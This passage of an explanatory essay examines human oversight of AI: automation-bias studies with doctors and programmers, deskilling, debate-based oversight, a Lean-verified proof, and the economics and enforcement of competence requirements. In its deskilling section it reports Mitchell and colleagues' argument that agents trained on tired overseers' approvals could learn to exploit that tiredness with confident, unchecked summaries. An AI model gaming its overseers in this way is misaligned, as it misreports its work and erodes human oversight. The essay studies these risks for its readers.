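The cited sources seem to have made a large difference. Doctors who thought that at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. Because the doctors judged the support for themselves, some may have been persuaded by the answer first and then viewed the sources more favorably. Either way, requiring doctors to answer first didn't stop some of them from deferring to the AI.

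Other medical studies mostly find that experience helps. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved diagnoses by less experienced doctors but not by specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

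### Programmers who couldn't spot a wrong specification

Experience seems to help less when programmers judge a description of what code should do. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) studied 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result has the properties it should have. The programmers saw short functions with AI-written assertions and had to say whether each assertion described its function correctly.

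Programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. For example, one function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. An incorrect assertion about it looked reasonable but would reject a correct result whenever the first list contained a shared item twice. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong.

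Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. Experience and expertise were self-reported, and a sample of 86 may be too small to detect a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that good programmers can also check specifications. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models might make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes could be harder to see.

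*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research showing that both novices and experts also struggle to find errors in the code itself. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports that novices solved more debugging problems with AI, while experienced programmers did slightly better without it. The paper suggests that programmers who know a language well develop an instinct for spotting AI's bad suggestions, but if the experienced programmers in this study had that instinct, it wasn't enough to make AI helpful to them overall.

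### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

A skilled overseer may not stay skilled. Mitchell and colleagues claim that overseeing AI agents degrades the overseer, and they describe how this could happen. An agent produces plans and output faster than a person can read them and keeps asking for permission to continue. The person begins to approve requests out of habit, or assumes that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning what they are told.

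Developers may make this worse if they treat approvals as a sign of good work and train the next version of the agent on them. Training would then favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, whether or not anyone had checked the work.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as it goes. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust.

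This reply shows that adapting will be harder, but people may still be able to do it. The evidence of decline is also limited. It includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither shows that people who oversee agents miss more errors after a year than at the start.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, are necessary but not enough to solve the problem, because people need good judgement to use an explanation and explanations can mislead. The experiments support this. When Chen and colleagues added written reasoning to the AI's verdicts, people followed more of the wrong verdicts. In Kaufman and Murali's study, comments on the assertions didn't improve programmers' accuracy, and incomplete comments made the programmers more confident.

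The objection is stronger for tools that settle a question than for tools that explain an answer. If a programmer has a tool that can prove whether two versions of a function always give the same result, they don't need to judge an explanation of why the results should match.

The last objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety rules require oversight now. They add that an AI trained on the approvals of tired overseers could learn to exploit their tiredness. A simpler reply is that people would have to establish that an AI was aligned before they could safely stop overseeing it, and establishing this is itself a difficult kind of oversight.

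Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, that employers plant known errors, and that people regularly do the work without AI. Withholding AI help at the start of a job until a person can do the work unaided would not put any of these measures in place.

### When the AI is better than its overseer

A reviewer who is good enough to improve a weak AI's work can make a strong AI's work worse. Suppose an AI is right in a proportion *p* of cases. A reviewer replaces a proportion *h* of its wrong answers with right ones, and a proportion *f* of its right answers with wrong ones. The reviewer improves the overall result only if:

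(1 − *p*) × *h* > *p* × *f*

Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound work. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, the reviewer corrects 10 percent of all cases and makes 4 percent wrong that were right, so accuracy rises to 86 percent. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewer corrects 2.5 percent and makes 4.75 percent wrong, so accuracy falls to about 93 percent.

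The skin doctors would also have done better on average by accepting all the AI's answers than by using their own judgement, because the AI was right in 87.5 percent of the cases.

The sum treats all errors as equally bad, but preventing one fatal mistake may outweigh making several harmless wrong corrections. It also assumes that the reviewer replaces the AI's answer with their own. A programmer who suspects a fault can run a test instead, so a false alarm wastes a few minutes but doesn't break working code. As AI improves, knowing how to investigate a doubt therefore becomes more important for overseers, and overruling the AI on their own judgement becomes less useful.

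### Using AI to check AI

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. An early proposal, made in 2018 by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI, was to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. The hope is that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer.

Early experiments were encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic gave people difficult questions and an unreliable chatbot to discuss them with. People using the chatbot did better than either they or the chatbot did alone. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between two AI models over questions about stories the judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had no such help. These models were much weaker than current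 ones, so the results don't show whether people could judge a debate between systems far more capable than themselves.

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists looked for errors in hospital prescriptions across 91 scenarios covering 16 specialties. Pharmacists working with a language model were 61 percent accurate, which was better than either the pharmacists or the model alone. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were about one and a half times as accurate as pharmacists alone. But they still missed many errors, and the AI was helping to check prescriptions rather than the work of a more capable AI.

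AI help can also make oversight worse, as the cited sources did for some of the skin doctors. The sources made both right and wrong answers more persuasive. Good assistance has to make it easier to tell the two apart. A reviewer might ask a second AI for the strongest evidence against an answer, or for a test the answer would fail if it were wrong.

### A proof that no person has checked line by line

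Mathematics now has an extreme case of people overseeing work they couldn't have done. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It came as computer code without a paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

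The code is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer does the checking because there are far too many steps for a person.

A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they did it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then confirmed that the proof was valid.

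People still had to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If someone had defined the function wrongly, the computer could have certified a flawless proof of a different theorem. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the statement carefully. Loeffler and Stoll had also published an account of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit what Claude was able to prove.

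Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, warns that people need to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it. The post discusses a large set of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), it says that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, while the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the code had passed every check could easily have assumed that it covered the whole result.

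None of the people who examined the formal statement could have proved the Riemann hypothesis unaided, so a rule requiring that ability would have left nobody to oversee the work. They still needed to know a lot of number theory to understand the problem, though understanding it takes much less skill than solving it. People usually learn number theory by proving easier things themselves.

Most work is harder to oversee in this way because it has no short, exact definition of success. A manager may ask for an enrolment page that "works properly" without deciding what should happen when two students take the last place at the same moment. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study had trouble even with one-line assertions about short functions. And a certificate shows that a result is right without explaining why, so it doesn't by itself help anyone understand the proof.

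### What should a gate test?

How much unassisted skill an overseer needs depends on what they have to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taking over when an AI fails from finding errors in its output. It also distinguishes checking individual outputs as they appear from monitoring a system's performance over time. A radiologist who corrects one report is checking an individual output, while a developer who looks for a gradual fall in accuracy over thousands of reports is monitoring performance.

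Someone who has to take over must be able to do the task, so a test of unassisted skill makes sense for them. Bainbridge's plant operators were in this position, and so is a programmer who has to repair a live system while the code assistant is down. For people who mainly check an AI's work, a gate should test checking directly. That involves at least three skills besides doing the task:

- Specifying: saying exactly what the work must achieve, and noticing when a specification leaves something out or asks for the wrong thing.
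- Sampling: choosing what to inspect when there is too much to read.
- Testing: finding a case in which faulty work would visibly fail.

Sampling matters most when an agent produces work in bulk. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes to a program, and ten of them are faulty. A programmer who reads 20 at random has a 66 percent chance of picking at least one faulty change. If they catch only half of the faults they read, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 40 percent. They could do better by starting with the changes that affect payments or private data, where a fault would do the most harm. But they should still read some at random, in case the agent makes mistakes in unexpected places.

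The company could therefore replace the single planted fault in the junior programmer's test with a feature request and a set of AI-written assertions, one of which would reject a correct result. It could then ask the programmer to choose which of 200 changes to read, and to write a test that exposes a fault in one of them. Some of the work should be sound, and some of the faulty work should come with a convincing explanation, because the skin doctors' results suggest that people can know the right answer and still be talked out of it.

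Shen and Tamkin's debugging results suggest that people may still need to learn a task by doing it before they can check it well. Nobody appears to have compared people who trained mainly by doing a task with people who spent the same time learning to specify the work, sample it and test it. Until someone does, a company has good reason to include unaided practice in training, but weak grounds for using unaided performance to decide who can oversee an AI.

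## What does withholding help cost, and who would enforce it?

Even if unaided skill makes people better overseers, requiring it before they can use AI would withhold help longest from the people who are slowest to learn a job, whose output AI often raises most.

### What customer-support workers gained

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. From late 2020, the company gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested replies and linked to relevant documents. Workers could use, edit or ignore each suggestion.

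Workers with the assistant solved 15 percent more customer problems per hour on average. The gain was 36 percent for the fifth of workers who had performed worst before they got it, while the top fifth showed no significant change. The best workers also solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems and got slightly lower ratings. Withholding the assistant until workers could do the job well unaided would have given it first to the people it helped least.

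Managers chose who got the assistant and when, so most of this evidence doesn't come from a randomised trial. But the researchers compared each worker's results before and after, and a pilot in which the company chose about 25 workers at random gave similar results.

New workers solved about 1.8 problems per hour at first. Those who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months. If the company had withheld the assistant until people could solve 2.5 problems per hour alone, a typical new worker would have waited at least eight months for it. Contact-centre workers leave at a rate of 60 percent a year, according to industry estimates, so many would have left before they qualified.

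When the assistant broke down, workers still finished chats about 15 to 25 percent faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was small for people who had used the assistant for only a month and larger after three months. It appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. This suggests that they learned from the assistant, perhaps because trying a suggested reply let them see how customers responded.

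*The Economics of Generative AI*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that the assistant probably didn't deskill the workers, but the evidence is limited. Outages were rare, and customers may have asked different kinds of questions during them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues knew only how long chats during outages lasted, so they couldn't tell whether workers solved as many problems without the assistant. They also didn't test whether people could spot a bad suggestion.

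Later work supports the finding that weaker workers gain more. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a 2024 field experiment at Alibaba with a similar pattern. On learning, though, several newer experiments point the other way, including Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers and the chess study.

The amount of work left to the person may explain the difference. The support assistant used GPT-3, a much weaker model than current ones. It made no suggestions in 30 to 40 percent of chats, and workers followed only 38 percent of the suggestions they got, so they still did most of the job themselves. A current AI agent could handle a whole conversation, which would leave a new worker with much less to practise.

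### Who would a gate treat unfairly?

Withholding AI help is hardest on people who have nobody good to teach them. At the software company, managers coached each worker once a week and often just pointed out a weak result, such as slow handling times, without explaining how to improve it. The AI assistant suggested specific things to say. Withholding it would have mattered less to someone with an excellent manager. Learning without AI can also take time and money, which were among the main reasons trainees gave up on the Knowledge of London.

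Some people would fail an unaided test because it measured the wrong thing. The assistant improved workers' written English, especially outside the United States, so someone in Manila who correctly diagnosed a payroll problem might still fail if the examiner marked the English in the reply.

Disabled people could face the same problem. A blind programmer may use AI to describe a diagram, and a programmer with dyslexia may use it to tidy up a written report. If an employer turns off all AI for a debugging test, the test also measures their sight or spelling. It would be fairer to turn off only the help with debugging. This is difficult when one assistant reads the code aloud and explains what is wrong with it, so the employer might need to provide a separate tool for reading aloud. In the United States, disability law already restricts tests that screen out disabled people unless the tests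 are job-related and consistent with business necessity.

Even a relevant test will fail some capable people. Suppose a good programmer finds 90 percent of planted faults and a weak one finds half.

| Test | Good programmer passes | Weak programmer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Find one fault | 90% | 50% |
| Find at least four of five faults | 92% | 19% |
| Same five-fault test, with one retake | 99% | 34% |

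The longer test keeps out many more weak programmers but hardly helps the good ones. A retake nearly eliminates wrongful failures but also lets more weak programmers through. An employer has to decide whether it is worse to fail a good programmer or pass a weak one, and the answer depends on what the programmer will be responsible for.

### Should adults be free to lose a skill?

Adults may reasonably object that they should decide which skills they keep. A shop owner who uses AI to design a poster may never want to learn design, and a bad poster mainly hurts the shop. Requiring the owner to pass a drawing test first would be hard to justify.

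The students with the letter calculator overestimated what they had memorised, and the chess players kept asking for moves although they knew it was bad for them. A defender of the gate could cite these findings to argue that people are poor judges of what they are losing. But the findings better support telling people how they perform without AI, or letting them lock their own settings, than overriding their choice.

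The argument for withholding AI help until a person can do the work unaided is much stronger when other people bear the risk. A patient can't tell whether the radiologist who signed a report could have read the scan without AI. The radiologist's skill protects the patient, so a hospital has good reason to require it even if the radiologist doesn't want to keep it.

This supports restricting roles more than restricting tools. Gaube and colleagues argue that human oversight requires an organisation to assign people to it and train them. The organisation could also test them at that point. A junior programmer could use the code assistant from the first day but couldn't approve changes to the payment system until they had passed the test. The junior would keep the benefits of AI and still have a reason to learn. Someone who didn't want to learn could choose other work.

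A gate on roles wouldn't stop a trainee from relying on AI for years and then failing, so the employer would still need to test trainees along the way. It also works poorly where nobody assigns the roles. If the shop owner uses AI to build a website that stores customers' card details, they are responsible for other people's safety even though nobody appointed them.

### Why a firm may keep too little skill

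Singh and colleagues explain why employers may not train skilled overseers without a rule requiring it, even if such overseers are valuable. In their model, a firm decides how much of the work to route through a worker who is less productive than the AI. Involving the worker lowers output now but builds skill for later, when the AI might fail.

Let *s* be the share of tasks the worker can do correctly alone, *α* the share the AI does correctly when it works, and *π* the chance that the AI fails. The worker's involvement, *h*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The expected share of tasks done correctly is:

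(1 − *π*) × [*α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*)] + *πs*

Here *δ* is how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result when the AI is working. By the next period, the worker's skill changes by:

(1 − *π*) × [*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*] × (*α* − *s*)

The rate of learning is *φ*, and *γ* is the rate at which skill fades.

Suppose the worker can do 50 of 100 tasks alone and the AI can do 80. The table applies the formulas with the illustrative values *δ* = 0.1, *φ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.3.

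| | AI fails 10% of the time | AI fails 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done now without involving the worker | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| Tasks done now with full involvement | 74.3 | 66.2 |
| Worker's later skill without involvement | 41.9 | 44.6 |
| Worker's later skill with full involvement | 51.4 | 53.6 |
| Extra tasks done later because of involvement | 0.9 | 3.6 |

With the less reliable AI, the firm gives up 1.8 tasks now and gains 3.6 later, though it would also have to pay the more skilled worker a higher wage. With the more reliable AI, it gives up 2.7 tasks and gains only 0.9, so it has no reason to involve the worker.

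The more reliable AI also makes the skill harder to keep, because the worker gets less practice at taking over. To stay at the same skill level, the worker's involvement has to be about 0.86, compared with 0.60 when the AI fails more often.

The firm does what is best for itself, counting only its own revenue. If patients or customers bear part of the harm when the AI fails, the firm will keep less skill than they would want.

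Workers can also leave and take their skill to a competitor. In 1962, the economist Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay for training that is equally useful elsewhere, because they would have to match what other employers offered the trained worker. In the model by Singh and colleagues, if workers give little weight to how much a job will teach them, firms involve them less than they would if nobody could leave.

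If workers care a lot about learning, firms may compete for them by offering more practice, but this may not help beginners. A firm whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, who are the cheapest to train to a useful standard. When firms have to compete for workers, they can gain more by giving practice to people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future pay the most. A junior programmer could therefore get less practice than a senior colleague.

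Two identical firms can behave differently. In one example, one firm involves its workers fully, while the other doesn't involve its own at all and later benefits when workers who gained skill at the first firm join it. The second firm earns about 4 percent more per worker. The example shows that free-riding is possible, but not that it is common. The AI in it fails 72 percent of the time at first and 48 percent later, which no firm would accept in a code assistant.

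The model doesn't include a test, so it gives no reason to prefer a competence gate over other ways of making people practise. It does suggest that a rule covering every firm in an industry could work better than voluntary restraint, because no firm could save money by leaving the training to its competitors.

### Could society lose shared knowledge?

The loss could also extend beyond one industry. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish general knowledge, which many people can use, from knowledge about one person's situation. A programmer who works out a rare bug fixes their own system and may also learn something that would help others. If an AI agent fixes the bug, the programmer loses little, but nobody posts the explanation on a public forum.

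In the economists' model, people learn in order to make better decisions for themselves and ignore what their learning adds to the general knowledge everyone shares. That knowledge goes out of date, so people have to keep replacing it. As AI gives better personal advice, people put less effort into learning. In the worst case, which the economists call knowledge collapse, the shared knowledge shrinks to nothing.

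A collapse in general knowledge can become self-sustaining only if the elasticity of effort, the percentage change in effort for each 1 percent change in its reward, is above 4. At exactly 4, a 10 percent fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about 34 percent. Above 4, a community can still keep its knowledge if it starts with enough and the AI isn't too accurate, but once the AI passes a certain level of accuracy, knowledge collapses from any starting point. Below 4, better AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't cause a self-sustaining collapse.

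Required training limits how much people cut back on study when AI makes it less useful. Doctors, for example, must still complete years of it. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, says that in such professions AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it. Withholding AI help until people can work unaided would set a similar minimum for study, but so would a compulsory course.

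This is the best reason to require learning even from people who don't oversee anything important, since their private efforts may add to what everyone knows, but it is quite speculative. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. It cites a 25 percent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but that decline doesn't show how much less people are learning.

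It also criticises the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider a version in which AI generates some general knowledge. Human effort can still collapse in that version, but some knowledge survives.

The proposed remedies differ from a gate that withholds help until a person can work unaided. According to the Stone Center, the model supports a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible and recommends better ways of pooling knowledge that people have checked. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better pooling always helps in their model. A cap on accuracy would be a strange way to protect patients because it would deliberately give their doctors worse advice.

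### Who could enforce a gate?

Schools can turn off AI in a classroom or an exam, but not at home. They also tend to set limits by age rather than skill. Guidelines that China's education ministry issued in 2025 bar primary pupils from using open-ended AI generators on their own and give older pupils more freedom. Like the age condition in England's calculator rule, these limits make a capable child wait as long as a struggling one.

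AI companies could reach learners at home, but they have mostly offered voluntary study modes. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a mode that guides students with questions and hints. When OpenAI launched its version in July, TechCrunch reported that students could easily switch back to ordinary ChatGPT and that parents and schools couldn't lock the setting. Students who want an answer will often leave such a mode, as many did when Kapoor and colleagues gave them a "See Solution" button.

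To withhold help until a person could do the work unaided, an AI company would have to know who the user was, what they were supposed to be learning and whether they had passed a test. The user could still go to another company or run a freely available model on their own computer.

Employers are better placed to enforce such a rule because they control workplace accounts and know what each person's job is. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) describes a rule at the energy company Shell that requires early-career staff to frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis before they use AI to refine it. The rule doesn't require them to show that they can do the work unaided.

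Goel and colleagues say Shell's early results include better questions and faster progress towards independent work, but they give no figures or comparison group. They work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on these matters. Their other examples include an Indian bank that holds AI-free sessions on the first Friday of each month. At France's data protection authority, managers assess whether staff can challenge AI output, which comes closer to testing the skill an overseer needs.

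Most employers seem to have done little about deskilling. Goel and colleagues surveyed 70 senior executives. Half said they already saw deskilling in their organisations, but only one in ten organisations had a company-wide strategy or targeted measures against it. These are executives' impressions, so they are better evidence of concern than of lost skill.

Valon's rule is closer to a competence gate than Shell's. Singh and colleagues, citing a 2026 article by Keren and colleagues, also mention a medical approach that requires people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. This guarantees that people practice, but they could meet the requirement without becoming skilled.

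Licensing bodies can require proof of skill from everyone in a profession, which removes the advantage of hiring people a competitor has trained. Many already make candidates take exams without AI. Candidates must pass these exams before they can practise, as London taxi drivers must pass the Knowledge of London, and the exams could also test whether candidates can find an AI's mistakes. Regulators of pilots and reactor operators also require recent practice. But most programmers don't need a licence, so no licensing body could impose such a test on them.

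Insurers might fill some of that gap. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026), who works at a compliance firm, models a company that promises to compensate clients if it fails to catch an AI's mistake. The promise costs less for a company with skilled staff, so it can help clients identify such companies. But a small company can't credibly promise more than it can pay, so it may need insurance to back a larger promise.

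Insurance helps clients tell skilled companies from unskilled ones only if the insurer checks how skilled the staff are. If the insurer charges both kinds of company the same premium, the insured part of the promise costs them the same, and clients learn nothing from it about a company's staff. This result is theoretical. Bauer suggests that insurers could inspect training logs, staffing rosters and records of practice drills, but they would learn more from tests with planted errors.

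Governments could require such evidence by law, but the European Union's AI Act does not. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they can still do the work when an automated part is unavailable.

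The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and exam marking, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original date may therefore no longer apply to employers.

Whenever the duties apply, they cover only the oversight role and don't restrict who may use AI. They also leave employers a lot of discretion. A hospital might reasonably consider a radiologist competent because of a licence, long experience and a course on the software, even if she hadn't read a scan without AI for years.
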